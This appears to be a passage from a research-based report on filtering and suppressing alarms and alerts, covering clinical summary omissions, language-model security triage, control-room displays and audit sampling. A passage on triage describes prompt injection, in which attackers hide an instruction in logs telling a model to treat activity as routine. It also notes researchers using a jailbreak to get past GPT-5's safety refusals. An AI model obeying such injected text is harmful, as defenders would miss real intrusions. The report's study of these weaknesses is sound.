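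Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each method for 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them.

| | OmitEHR | Language model judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed as omissions by at least one doctor | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both doctors | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Confirmed omissions per summary (at least one doctor) | 5.64 | 3.32 |
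| Summaries with an omission that both doctors confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The summaries in the last row came from a capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet 24 of the 25 lacked something that both doctors considered clinically meaningful. The doctors may have been somewhat too ready to call a sentence meaningful, because each candidate sentence came with a short explanation of its background, and the researchers included no unimportant sentences as a check.

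The study measured how many of OmitEHR's suggestions were right, but not how many omissions it missed, which would have required doctors to read about 580 sentences per admission. Some indirect evidence suggests that it misses many. By the researchers' broad definition, 37% of sentences were important, or about 220 per admission, and the top 100 sentences contained on average about half of these. Many of the other important sentences may repeat the same facts, so the share of missed facts could be much smaller.

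A model trained on clinicians' habits also learns their blind spots, just as the alert rankings trained on analysts' past dismissals learn the analysts' blind spots. If clinicians have rarely mentioned a warning sign, OmitEHR will rank it low, so no language model will check whether the summary covers it.

### A statistical limit on missed omissions

OmitEHR limits how much a clinician has to read but can't guarantee finding any particular share of the omissions. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a related project with some of the same researchers, instead limits the average share of omissions that stay hidden, and shows the clinician as many sentences as that requires.

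The limit in the main experiments was 15%, and calibration worked as follows:

1. A strong language model (GPT-5) goes through a set of example documents and their summaries. It marks each source sentence that is important but missing from the summary. These are the true omissions.
2. A cheaper model (GPT-5-mini) gives every source sentence two scores between 0 and 1, one for how important it is and one for how likely it is to be missing.
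3. CARE will show a sentence to the clinician only if both scores reach their thresholds. There are 21 possible values for each threshold, so there are 21 × 21, or 441, pairs to choose from.
4. For any pair, the loss on a document is the share of its true omissions that stay hidden. If a document has ten omissions and CARE shows eight, the loss is 20%.
5. CARE tests the pairs in a fixed order, starting with thresholds of zero, which show everything. A pair passes if such low losses would occur at most 5% of the time when the true average loss was above 15%. Testing stops at the first failure.
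6. Among the pairs that passed, CARE uses the one that shows the fewest sentences.

The fixed order in step 5 limits the chance that an unsafe pair passes by luck. If all 441 pairs were slightly too strict and CARE tested every one, up to 22 (5%) could pass by chance. With a fixed order, an unsafe pair can pass only if the earliest unsafe pair in the order does, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This gives 95% confidence that the average loss is no more than 15%.

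The same reasoning gives the minimum number of example documents. If the true average loss is above 15%, then more than 15% of documents have some loss, so the chance that *n* documents all have no loss is less than 0.85^*n*. This bound is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19, so CARE needs at least 19.

CARE stayed within its limit on average in all five sets of documents, but the amount of text it showed varied widely.

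| Source documents | Sentences per document | Sentences shown for review | Average share of omissions still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 8 | 2 (26%) | 2% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 15 (29%) | 6% |
| Hospital stays | 115 | 71 (62%) | 10% |
| Records for discharge summaries | 359 | 236 (66%) | 9% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 122 (72%) | 7% |

For hospital stays, the summary alone was about 17 sentences long, 85% shorter than the original 115. With another 71 sentences to review, the clinician has 88 to read, only 23% fewer than the original.

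This is only partly because CARE shows unnecessary sentences. For hospital stays, 49% of source sentences were labelled as omissions, or about 56 per document, which is more than a 17-sentence summary could include. About 70% of the sentences CARE showed were true omissions by this standard. Even a perfect detector would have to show about 41% of the source to reduce the average loss to 15%. A narrower definition of "important" would make the review much shorter, but the limit would cover fewer facts.

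Controlling inventions took much less checking than controlling omissions. For the same hospital stays, CARE kept the chance that a summary contained an unflagged invention below 15% by flagging about two of the summary's 17 sentences. A reader goes through the summary to check for inventions, but has to go through the source to check for omissions.

The limit on omissions is also weak because it applies only to the average. In the three sets of long documents, 56% to 94% of documents still had at least one hidden omission. All omissions count equally, so hiding one out of 20 is a loss of 5%, even if it concerns a dangerous allergy. Bedi and colleagues suggest weighting omissions by severity in future work.

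The limit also depends on how GPT-5 labels omissions. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the doctor–patient conversations themselves, the average loss was 7% by one clinician's labels and 21% by the other's. The sample is small, but 21% is above the limit.

Three clinicians tried CARE in 75 reviews. They highlighted 50% of the omissions without it and 60% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure rose to 79% when sentences marked only by CARE were also counted. Reviews with CARE took no longer, at about 11 minutes each.

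The 79% figure counts a mark on the screen as equivalent to a clinician noticing the problem, but clinicians independently highlighted only about half of the omissions that CARE flagged. An automated check of the edited summaries found that clinicians reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE. CARE may have drawn attention to more omissions without making the final summaries more complete.

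### Dividing triage among several agents

Security teams use language models mainly for triage, or deciding which alerts need investigation. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) splits this work among several agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a log search. A coordinating agent manages the process. Another reads the alert and chooses which of seven investigation routines to run, such as one for unusual logins. Agents for those routines look up logs, user records and other evidence. One routine calls for action if the same user appears in two places more than 500 miles apart without enough time to travel between them. A final agent combines the findings into a report.

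If any routine finds that an alert needs action, the report must recommend action. If two routines each have a 20% chance of missing a real attack and their errors are independent, both will miss it only 4% of the time. But their errors may well be correlated, especially if all the agents run on the same model. The rule also can't help if the second agent never chose the routine that would have found the attack.

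| | One agent, no tools | One agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for alerts that need action | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Typical time per alert | 28 seconds | 45 seconds | 152 seconds |
| Text processed (tokens, or word fragments) | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |

CORTEX was more accurate than a single agent but processed almost six times as much text as a single agent with tools. Wei and colleagues don't report how many real attacks it dismissed. Its F1 score, the measure also used for AlertGuardian's filter, was 0.78. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of 0.78 is possible with any recall from 64% to 100%, so CORTEX could have dismissed anywhere from none to 36% of the alerts that needed action. The researchers also report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 25% to 14%, but their definition could refer to either false alarms or wrongly dismissed alerts.

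### Real attacks that models dismissed

Jajodia and colleagues measured wrong dismissals directly. They gave four models 135 alerts with recordings of the network traffic and asked whether each alert was true. Fifty-five alerts came from real attack traffic in two public datasets, and the other 80 were false alarms.

| Model | True alerts dismissed (of 55) | False alarms passed on as true (of 80) |
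|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 (2%) | 7 (9%) |
| GPT-5 | 3 (5%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 (7%) | 12 (15%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 (15%) | 34 (43%) |

GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy but dismissed three of the 55 true alerts, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet dismissed one. A team that chose its model by accuracy would have picked the one that missed more attacks. The difference is only two alerts, though, and the data are consistent with long-run dismissal rates of up to about 10% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15% for GPT-5.

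The smaller dataset had only five true alerts, and every model dismissed one of them. If they all dismissed the same one, comparing the outputs of several models would not have caught the mistake.

Suppose a team gets 15,000 alerts a day and, as in the earlier example, only one or two of them are true. A model that dismissed 5% of true alerts would lose one about every two weeks. Many attacks set off several alerts, so the team might still catch the intruder through another one. But nobody reopens a closed case without a reason, so the team wouldn't learn what share of true alerts the model dismisses unless someone rechecked a sample.

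The team could also still face many false alarms. A model that forwarded 9% of them would leave the team with about 1,300 a day. GPT-5 forwarded none of the 80 false alarms, but that result is consistent with a true rate of almost 4%, which would mean more than 500 a day.

The models did worse when they had to reconstruct a whole attack. Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models on 25 scenarios with 229 questions, such as which file an intruder had downloaded. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering an average of 82% of questions correctly per scenario, but it got every answer right in only eight scenarios. Across all questions, it gave up on fewer than 2%, ran out of turns on 5%, and confidently gave a wrong answer on 11%. A report assembled from such answers would often contain an error that readers could not detect from the wording.

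The strongest of these models, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, were new in 2025, and their lead over older ones such as GPT-4o-mini shows how quickly results can improve. The alerts may also have been easier than the ones that matter most. Many came from noisy attacks, such as attempts to flood a server with traffic, which leave more traces than a patient intruder like the ones at Target. Few teams would worry much about whether a model can recognise such noisy attacks.

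An attacker can also write part of what the model reads, because logs include file names, web requests and email text. The attacker could hide an instruction there to treat the activity as routine. Wei and colleagues list this attack, known as prompt injection, among CORTEX's weaknesses. Hostile material caused a different problem for GPT-5, which triggered policy-violation errors in Jajodia and colleagues' tests. They had to use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules, to get it to complete all the scenarios.

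## Displays, situation awareness and the effect of fewer alarms

After software filters, groups, ranks or summarises the alarms, an operator still has to work out from the screen what is going on. Researchers call the result situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley described these as three levels in the late 1980s and devised a widely used way to measure them.

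### Perceiving, understanding and anticipating

Suppose the outlet valve of a vessel shuts by mistake. The liquid level passes 80% and keeps rising by two percentage points a minute. An operator who notices the high reading has perceived the problem. One who sees that liquid is flowing in but not out has understood it, and one who works out that the vessel will be full in ten minutes has anticipated what comes next.

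| Level | What the operator knows | How compression can help | How compression can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The liquid is above 80% | Fewer other messages compete with the alarm | A filter removes the alarm |
| Understanding | More liquid is flowing in than out | One group shows the level alarm next to the valve alarm | A group blames the alarm on a harmless cause |
| Anticipation | The vessel will be full in ten minutes | One trend line replaces a series of messages | A short message leaves out how fast the level is rising |

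A display can improve one level of situation awareness and harm another. An incident titled "Outlet valve shut" gives the operator the cause immediately, but if the display omits the rate of rise, the operator can't tell whether ten minutes remain or two hours. The rate also affects which problem should come first. A vessel at 81% and rising quickly is more urgent than one that has stood at 90% all day.

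Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is to stop a simulation, blank the screens and ask operators about the state of the plant. An operator who knows which screen to check but hasn't memorised the reading therefore scores poorly, even though relying on the screen may be a sensible way to work.

### Tiles, lists and diagrams

Older control rooms show alarms on tiles, which are small labelled windows that light up. Each tile has a fixed place, so experienced operators can recognise an alarm by its position without reading it. Computer screens also allow message lists, which add a line of text for each new alarm, and plant diagrams, where a pump's symbol might flash or change colour.

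Stanton, Harrison and colleagues point out in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that once an operator has acknowledged a tile, it looks like the other lit tiles, so the panel no longer shows which alarm came first. They add that a list keeps the order but doesn't show where in the plant the alarms are, and the early ones scroll out of sight. If a screen has room for 30 lines and alarms arrive at 25 a minute, as they did at the end of the Milford Haven incident, each one stays visible for 72 seconds.

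The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) reviews earlier comparisons of alarm displays. In one, 24 trainees at a chemical plant did worse when alarms appeared one after another as text than when they appeared side by side, especially when there were many alarms. In another, 15 licensed nuclear operators got information faster from tiles than from a screen. Other experiments found no clear advantage for tiles, and several changed the filtering along with the display, so nobody could tell which had made the difference.

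The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore sponsored an experiment that varied these features separately. Six crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, worked in a full control-room simulator at Halden in Norway. Each crew handled 16 upsets, such as a burst steam generator tube or the loss of the main transformer in a snowstorm. The researchers tested eight combinations of display, filtering and treatment of minor alarms, and each crew used every combination in one simple upset and one complex one.

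One display had tiles for about 1,400 alarms, spread over eight screens. Another had tiles only for important alarms and a list for the rest. The remaining one combined a list with alarms inside diagrams of the plant. The 12 operators ranked them as follows:

| Display | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles for all alarms | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A few tiles and a list | 8 | 2 | 2 |
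| Diagrams and a list | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Operators liked having the key alarms on tiles, where nothing important was out of view. One operator thought tiles old-fashioned at first but preferred them by the end. With hundreds of tiles, though, a new alarm was sometimes hard to find among those already lit. The alarm list gave the time, order and size of each deviation, which operators needed to work out how an upset had begun. When many alarms came in, they stopped using the list and were reluctant to scroll. Diagrams made it easier to connect an alarm with the equipment around it, but some alarms were on pages that nobody had open, and the symbols didn't show whether a reading was too high or too low.

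An expert scored each crew's response against the best possible one. In simple upsets, crews averaged 88 with tiles for all alarms and 75 with a few tiles and a list. In complex upsets, they averaged 70 and 73, so the advantage of having every alarm in a fixed place seems to disappear. The researchers suggest using all three formats together, with tiles to attract attention, diagrams to show how problems connect and a list for the details. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* makes a similar proposal for electricity networks, where software could link selected critical alarms to their place in the network diagram.

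How operators use a display may matter as much as its format. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a trial with 45 operators at Sasol's Secunda site in South Africa. They faced six simulated alarm floods, which averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes, only about 30 of them distinct. The researchers compared an ordinary list with two displays that placed an overview of the plant above the list, and they taught all the operators to pick one area of equipment and read only its alarms.

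Operators who worked this way showed better awareness of the problems, and the method helped more with an overview arranged by time than with the ordinary list. But many went back to reading one long list, as they did at work. Some thought they did better that way, because they noticed fewer alarms and didn't know what they were missing. The operators chose their own methods, so the difference in awareness may be because the best operators were more likely to choose the recommended one.

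Sasol later installed the time-based display in a control room for three months. All the operators in one area and half of those in the other chose it over their old list. Sasol adopted the display on Honeywell's control system, and one of the researchers worked for Honeywell, so the favourable account is not fully independent.

### Hiding minor alarms or moving them to a second list

The Halden experiment also compared two ways of handling alarms that the filters classified as unimportant. The software either suppressed them, so that operators had to ask to see them, or moved them to a separate screen without a sound. Ten of the 12 operators preferred suppression. They said the list on the separate screen rarely contained anything useful, could distract them, and was one they might mistake for the main list when in a hurry.

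But they did not want the software to delete the alarms. After a reactor shuts down, for instance, operators use many routine alarms to check that pumps and valves have responded correctly. The NRC's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), which revises the commission's guidance for reviewing control-room designs, stresses that operators need access to suppressed alarms.

Suppression did less well in the measurements than in the operators' opinions. Compared with a second list, suppression gave operators better situation awareness early in an upset but worse awareness late in one. The researchers could not explain the early advantage, since few alarms are active then. The later disadvantage might come from the loss of those routine confirmations, although operators' other scores did not fall along with their situation awareness.

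Operators also rated their own workload. The averages suggest that suppression becomes more demanding when it hides more:

| Share of alarms the filters removed | Second list | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 39 | 37 |
| About 75% | 37 | 41 |

These differences are small, and the choice between the two methods may matter less than it seems. Operators who won't scroll down a list when they are busy probably won't open a separate list of suppressed alarms either. If that list were on a second screen, they could at least notice an unexpected alarm without deciding to look for one.

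### Fewer alarms in a nuclear control room

Filtering is mainly meant to help operators perform better, and the Halden researchers tested whether it does by comparing three levels. The first showed every alarm. The second removed nuisance alarms, such as status messages, brief crossings of a limit and alarms about equipment that was switched off, which cut the total by about 50%. The third also removed redundant alarms, such as "level high" when "level very high" was already active, and cut the total by about 75%.

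Ten of the 12 operators liked the strongest filtering best, and the other two ranked it second. All 12 ranked the unfiltered version last.

The crews' performance hardly changed. Every crew detected the upsets and handled them effectively, and filtering had no significant effect on how the plant behaved. With one type of display, task scores averaged 76 with the strongest filtering and 68 with moderate filtering. But crews with no filtering scored about the same as those with the strongest, when they should have scored lowest if removing alarms helped.

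Some of the scattered effects are probably due to chance. The researchers ran many statistical tests and used a significance threshold of 10% rather than the usual 5%, so about one test in ten would have come out significant even if filtering had no effect. They knew this and gave more weight to results that several tests supported.

The researchers considered whether the experiment was at fault, but concluded that the scenarios were varied enough, that crews had room to improve and that the measures were broad enough to detect a difference. They attributed the result to all the alarm systems being well designed, the control room offering plenty of other information, and skilled operators adapting their methods to what they had. One operator said he stopped using the alarms once he had recognised the problem and turned to the process diagrams. Several operators noticed the filtering mainly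 after an upset was over.

This explanation is plausible, but six crews are too few to distinguish no effect from a modest one. The researchers wanted someone to repeat part of the experiment in a conventional control room, where operators have fewer other displays and may depend more on alarms.

### From 250 alarms to five

A later experiment cut the number of alarms by much more. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, written by the researchers, describes a test with 11 operators from a Canadian plant that makes ethylene, a raw material for plastics. In a simulator, a refrigeration compressor stopped, and the operator had to close valves, shut off pumps and burn off excess gas in a flare. While doing this, the operator also had to discover that one valve was still open although the screen showed it as closed, the reverse of the faulty valve at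 Milford Haven.

The ordinary alarm system produced about 250 alarms. A state-based system, which hid the alarms expected once the compressor had stopped, produced about five. Separately, the researchers switched on or off a program that carried out most of the shutdown and reduced the operator's control actions from about 120 to eight.

Both changes lowered the workload that operators reported. The program also reduced flaring, but the article is inconsistent about whether the new alarms did. It reports that about the same amount of gas went to the flare with either alarm system, yet it lists flaring as affected by alarm design in the heading of its results table. In its conclusion, it credits the new alarms and the program together with cutting response time, workload and flaring by 35% to 70%.

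The journal version, *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022), helps to resolve this. It also covers a third alarm system, which engineers had reviewed but which did not adapt to the state of the plant. According to its abstract, both alarm management and automation significantly affected workload and performance. But the researchers used a MANOVA, which tests whether a change affects several outcomes taken together, so a large drop in workload can produce a significant result even if flaring stays the same.

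The paper's highlights list lower workload and better performance as benefits of the automation, but only lower workload as a benefit of the state-based alarms. Another highlight lists both benefits for alarm improvements and automation together. Most likely, going from 250 alarms to five made the work feel easier without measurably reducing flaring, and the large savings came from the automation or from combining it with the state-based alarms.

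The researchers measured flaring as the total gas burned from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve. Finding the valve sooner would usually have lowered that total, so the similar totals suggest that removing 98% of the alarms did not help operators find it much faster. If the control system registered the valve as closed, an alarm on its position would not have revealed the fault, and operators had to infer it from other readings. With only 11 operators, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from fewer alarms.

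### Experiments in which filtering did not help

Stanton and colleagues argue that operators use alarms to follow what the plant is doing, as well as to decide when to act. An apparently redundant alarm may therefore still be useful. At one fertiliser plant, operators acted on only 7% of alarms, but if software hid the other 93%, they might have to search elsewhere for the information those alarms gave them.

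Stanton and colleagues' main example is a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita of a nuclear plant alarm system that colour-coded alarms and reduced their number by 80%. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. Stanton and colleagues treat this as an increase in workload. Sanquist and Fujita suggested instead that the extra actions could reflect better diagnosis and control. This is possible, but it doesn't explain well why the work took longer.

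The NRC's review gives a more favourable account of what appears to be the same system, with the same meanings for red, yellow and green. Nine crews of three recognised the initial fault no faster with this system than with an ordinary one, but they found a second fault faster in three of four scenarios and took corrective action sooner in two of four. The review also mentions an earlier study by Fujita and Sanquist that recorded the thoughts of three operators as they worked. The best-known evidence against filtering comes from only those three people if the 1989 paper used the same recordings.

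Stanton and colleagues also cite a 1985 experiment at Halden with seven crews of two. Crews detected 81% of faults that occurred early in an upset but only 51% of those that occurred late, when many alarms were already active. A filter that removed half of the alarms made little difference. In one condition, the researchers changed the display and the filter together, which makes the result harder to interpret.

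EPRI got a better result when its software hid the alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown. Operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with ordinary alarm tiles. But one operator objected that the timing of the normal alarms helps a crew understand what is happening.

The positive results mostly concern a second fault or an unusual alarm, while filtering has rarely helped crews recognise the first fault. This makes sense because the first fault usually comes before the flood of alarms, while crews have to pick out a later one from among the other alarms. The 1985 experiment is the exception, perhaps because halving a very long list still leaves a long list.

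### Is it the rate or the share of relevant alarms?

A filter that removes unimportant alarms makes alarms less frequent and increases the share that matter. Stanton and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects, with 45 volunteers in nine groups of five.

Messages from a real power plant appeared in a scrolling list. Participants had to click one of four buttons if the highlighted message was a target, or a fifth if it was not. In between, they compared pairs of rotated shapes, which stood in for an operator's other work. Targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of messages, and a new message arrived every one, four or eight seconds.

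People detected targets less well at one message a second than at the two slower rates, and they did about equally well at those two. If rate made no difference, an effect this large would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time, just under the usual limit of 5%. The share of targets had no significant effect.

The volunteers were not operators, and clicking a button is much less work than handling an alarm. They also faced message rates far above those in a normal control room. One message every eight seconds is 75 in ten minutes, more than seven times the usual threshold for an alarm flood, and one a second is 600. At the one-second rate, people had to read a message, decide and move the mouse within a second, so the result may partly reflect how fast they could use a mouse.

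The groups were also small, with 15 people at each share of targets. A comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only large differences, of about one standard deviation or more.

A further problem is how the researchers scored detection. They used an index that depends on a person's hit rate, *H*, and false-alarm rate, *F*:

score = 0.5 + (*H* − *F*) × (1 + *H* − *F*) / (4 × *H* × (1 − *F*))

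This index is meant to measure how well people can tell targets from other messages, regardless of how willing they are to call something a target. Someone who catches 90% of targets and wrongly marks 10% of other messages scores 0.94. Someone who catches 80% of targets and wrongly marks only 1.5% of other messages also scores 0.94, despite missing twice as many targets.

The low-prevalence effect comes mainly from people becoming less willing to answer "present", so an index designed to exclude willingness would probably not detect it. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that people miss more alarms when relevant ones are rare.

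The effect of rate supports filtering during the worst floods, since a filter that removes half the messages also halves the rate. Stanton and colleagues reply that operators rarely have to sort alarms as they arrive and can usually go back to them later. They recommend putting more effort into deciding which conditions should trigger an alarm and into better displays. They also cite an experiment with a more realistic simulation, in which control-room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute as long as they had no other tasks.

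### Out of the loop

Software that decides which alarms an operator sees is a form of automation, and people who leave a task to automation can lose track of what it is doing. If it then fails, they may notice late or struggle to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Johnson (2025) treats the trade-off as established and cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how the results correlated with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means that the outcome always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

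| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped with routine work and hurt when people had to take over. The pattern was much stronger in experiments comparing automation that only gathers or interprets information with automation that also chooses what to do. There, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, though these figures come from at most six experiments.

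An alarm filter only selects information, so by this account it should do less harm than a program that also decides on a response. AlertGuardian's language model is closer to the riskier type of program, because it decides whether an engineer needs to act and proposes a solution.

The meta-analysis has clear limits. Most experiments did not report effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues could use only the order of the conditions and whether the differences were statistically significant. Most participants were students. The results varied considerably, and four of the 11 experiments on situation awareness found no relationship.

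Researchers have since argued about how useful such averages are. The engineer David Kaber pointed to inconsistent results between individual experiments and questioned whether the model could guide design. Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others could address some of these concerns. Wickens helped develop the model and co-wrote the meta-analysis.

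Jamieson and Skraaning are more sceptical, doubting that experimental data can predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system, because such systems behave in ways that cannot be inferred from their parts. They would rather build design principles from studies of complex work settings. On this view, a correlation of −0.34 from mostly simple laboratory tasks is little help in predicting how a refinery crew would cope with a faulty filter.

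Those averages may not capture one way a filter can fail. The figures for performance after a breakdown come from experiments in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task themselves. A filter that hides one important alarm still handles all the others correctly, so nothing prompts the operator to take over.

### What happens when the filter is wrong

In the 16 scenarios of the Halden experiment, operators did not identify any important information that the filters had removed. The researchers therefore had no known case of a harmful filtering error to study, and their finding that filtering barely affected performance applies to filters that worked.

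Sixteen scenarios are also too few to show that harmful errors are rare. If a filter hid an important alarm in one upset out of 100, there would be an 85% chance (0.99^16) of seeing no such error in 16 randomly chosen upsets. Finding no errors in 16 is consistent with a true rate as high as 17%. Running the same scenarios with six crews gives more information about the crews but very little about the filter, because it responds to the same faults in much the same way each time.

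The upsets were also not a random sample, because specialists who knew the plant wrote them, and the researchers revised the alarm systems after a pilot study. At the ethylene plant, operators dealt with a compressor failure. They had an emergency procedure for it, and the software had a matching set of alarms. They also knew in advance that a valve would fail, though not which one. An operator in a real upset has no such warning and may take a short, orderly alarm list as a sign that nothing else is wrong.

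A direct test would compare the performance of crews who see the full alarm list with that of crews whose filter hides an alarm they need, without their knowledge. The Halden researchers' explanation suggests that some crews would cope, because they would find the fault on the process diagrams. That would work only if a diagram showed the fault, someone had that page open, and there was enough time left to act.

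Several of the Halden operators worried that the strongest filtering might remove something important, and one said he wanted as few alarms as possible only on the assumption that the filter's logic was 100% correct.

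## Checking what has been suppressed

The Halden operators could not tell whether the filter's logic was correct, because checking it requires looking at what the filter hid. Vendors and researchers more often report the percentage of alerts removed, which measures how much reading a filter saves but not how many important alerts it hides. AlertGuardian, for example, removed 95% of one platform's alerts. A program that deleted 19 of every 20 alerts at random would achieve the same percentage and hide 95% of the important ones.

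### What to report beside the percentage

A fair description of a filter also includes how many real conditions it hid at each level of severity, how much delay it added to the alerts it let through, and how long an operator needs to get from the screen to the raw data. Here are two invented filters, each tested on 550 real conditions:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts removed | 95% | 90% |
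| Real conditions hidden | 14 of 550 | 60 of 550 |
| Severe conditions hidden | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Typical delay added to severe alerts | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time to open the raw reading | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |

Most plants should choose filter B, even though filter A looks better on the first two rows. The last row matters because operators spend about 49 seconds on an average alarm, so few would make a 90-second check during an alarm flood. A plant can measure how long the check takes with a stopwatch during a drill.

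Counting misses requires someone to decide which hidden alerts mattered, and operators often disagree about that. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, Atkinson (2015) had qualified operators at a British plant rate the same simulated alarms with a questionnaire from EEMUA's guide. Agreement was 0.18 among 13 operators in one exercise and 0.20 among six in another, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 13 who rated one alarm, two thought it required action, three thought it required a check, three thought it only needed to be noted, and five found it of little use.

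All 13 agreed that another alarm required action, so people may agree more about the clearest cases. Reviewers of suppressed alerts still need a written definition of "important", such as "the operator had to act within 30 minutes". Two people should judge each doubtful alert separately.

### What a random check can show

Suppose a team reads 300 suppressed alerts, chosen at random, and none of them mattered. If a share *p* of all suppressed alerts are important, the chance of finding none in the sample is:

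(1 − *p*)^300

When *p* is 1%, this comes to about 5%. The team could have found nothing even if one suppressed alert in 100 was important, so with 95% confidence it can rule out only rates above 1%. If a large sample of *n* alerts contains no important ones, this limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

AlertGuardian's filter suppressed about 285,000 alerts a day on that platform. If a check of 300 suppressed alerts found no mistakes, the filter could still be wrongly hiding up to 2,850 alerts a day. The sample can't establish whether the true number is far lower, or zero.

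| Alerts read, none important | Highest plausible rate | Wrongly hidden per day, at most | Reading time at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,850 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 285 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 28 | 500 hours |

A team that reads 300 alerts a day will reach the last row in 100 days, if the filter and the mix of alerts stay the same. To be 95% confident that the filter suppressed no important alerts on a particular day, the team would have to read 95% of that day's suppressed alerts, or about 271,000.

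Finding one important alert in the sample of 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 4,500 a day. A team that finds one should look for others with the same cause before treating it as an isolated mistake.

Medical researchers use the rule of three when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied. The same applies to alerts. If reviewers find no important alerts among 300 but overlook 30% of important ones, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, the 300 count as only 210, and the upper limit on the share of alerts that are important rises from 1% to 1.4%.

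### Sampling by severity and rarity

A purely random sample consists mostly of common, minor alerts. Suppose 3,000 of the 285,000 suppressed alerts concern severe conditions, such as fire or a gas leak. A random sample of 300 would include about three of them. Even if none of the three was important, as many as 63% of the severe alerts, or about 1,900 a day, could still be important.

The team would learn more by choosing 200 alerts from the severe group and 100 from the minor group. The rule of three also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If all 200 severe alerts were unimportant, the limit for that group would fall to 1.5%, or 45 a day. The limit for the minor group would rise from about 1% to 3%, which is usually worth accepting for a tighter limit on severe alerts.

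Rare kinds of alert need separate treatment. A kind that occurs once a day has a 1 in 950 chance of appearing in that day's random sample, so the team would read one about every two and a half years. The team could instead read every suppressed alert of any kind that occurred fewer than five times in the past month. If there were 100 such kinds, this would add at most 400 alerts a month, or about 13 a day.

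Some of the sample should stay random because severity labels can be wrong. If an engineer has labelled a dangerous condition as minor, a sample drawn mostly from the severe group will rarely include it.

### Replaying past incidents

A team can also run the recorded alerts from past incidents through the current filter and check whether the ones that mattered would have reached the screen, and how late they would have arrived. This takes little work once the recordings exist, and engineers can repeat it whenever they change a rule.

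The test is fair only if the replayed incidents weren't used to design or tune the filter. A rule written after a particular accident will naturally handle that accident, so engineers should set some incidents aside for testing only. Few plants have many to spare, and a filter that passes 20 replays out of 20 could still fail 14% of such incidents. Replays also leave out faults that nobody recognised at the time.

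### Inserting test alerts

An inserted test is a fake alert with a known correct response. If engineers insert it as a sensor reading, before the filter, it tests every later stage, including the operator. Suppose they insert 40 readings that should each lead to a response. Two never reach the screen, and operators fail to respond to four others. The filter's failure rate is 5% (2 of 40), the operators' is about 11% (4 of 38), and the whole chain's is 15% (6 of 40).

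Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software adds a false image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. Airports generally keep their detection rates secret, but the tests described earlier exposed large failures among radiologists and Anthropic's testers.

These tests can also keep people alert, but in Becker and colleagues' experiments they mostly helped people notice targets similar to the added ones. A plant that always inserts the same gas alarm may therefore train its operators to notice little besides that alarm.

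About 300 tests would all have to succeed to show with 95% confidence that the chain loses fewer than 1% of such alerts. At one test per eight-hour shift, that takes 100 days. Operators would spend only about four hours in total handling the tests, at 49 seconds each. Confusion is a more serious problem. Operators may respond slowly to a real alarm if they suspect it is a test, or shut down a healthy plant if they mistake a test for a real alarm, so someone has to reveal each test before it leads to a harmful action.

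### Comparing with a period without suppression

Sampling and replays measure what a filter hides, but operators might have missed just as much through overload without the filter. A plant can measure the net effect by switching suppression on and off for randomly chosen shifts and comparing the results.

Accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of the effects of suppression. If a severe incident happens once a year on average, a month without suppression has only an 8% chance of including one. Response times, missed test alerts and problems that staff discovered late are more practical measures.

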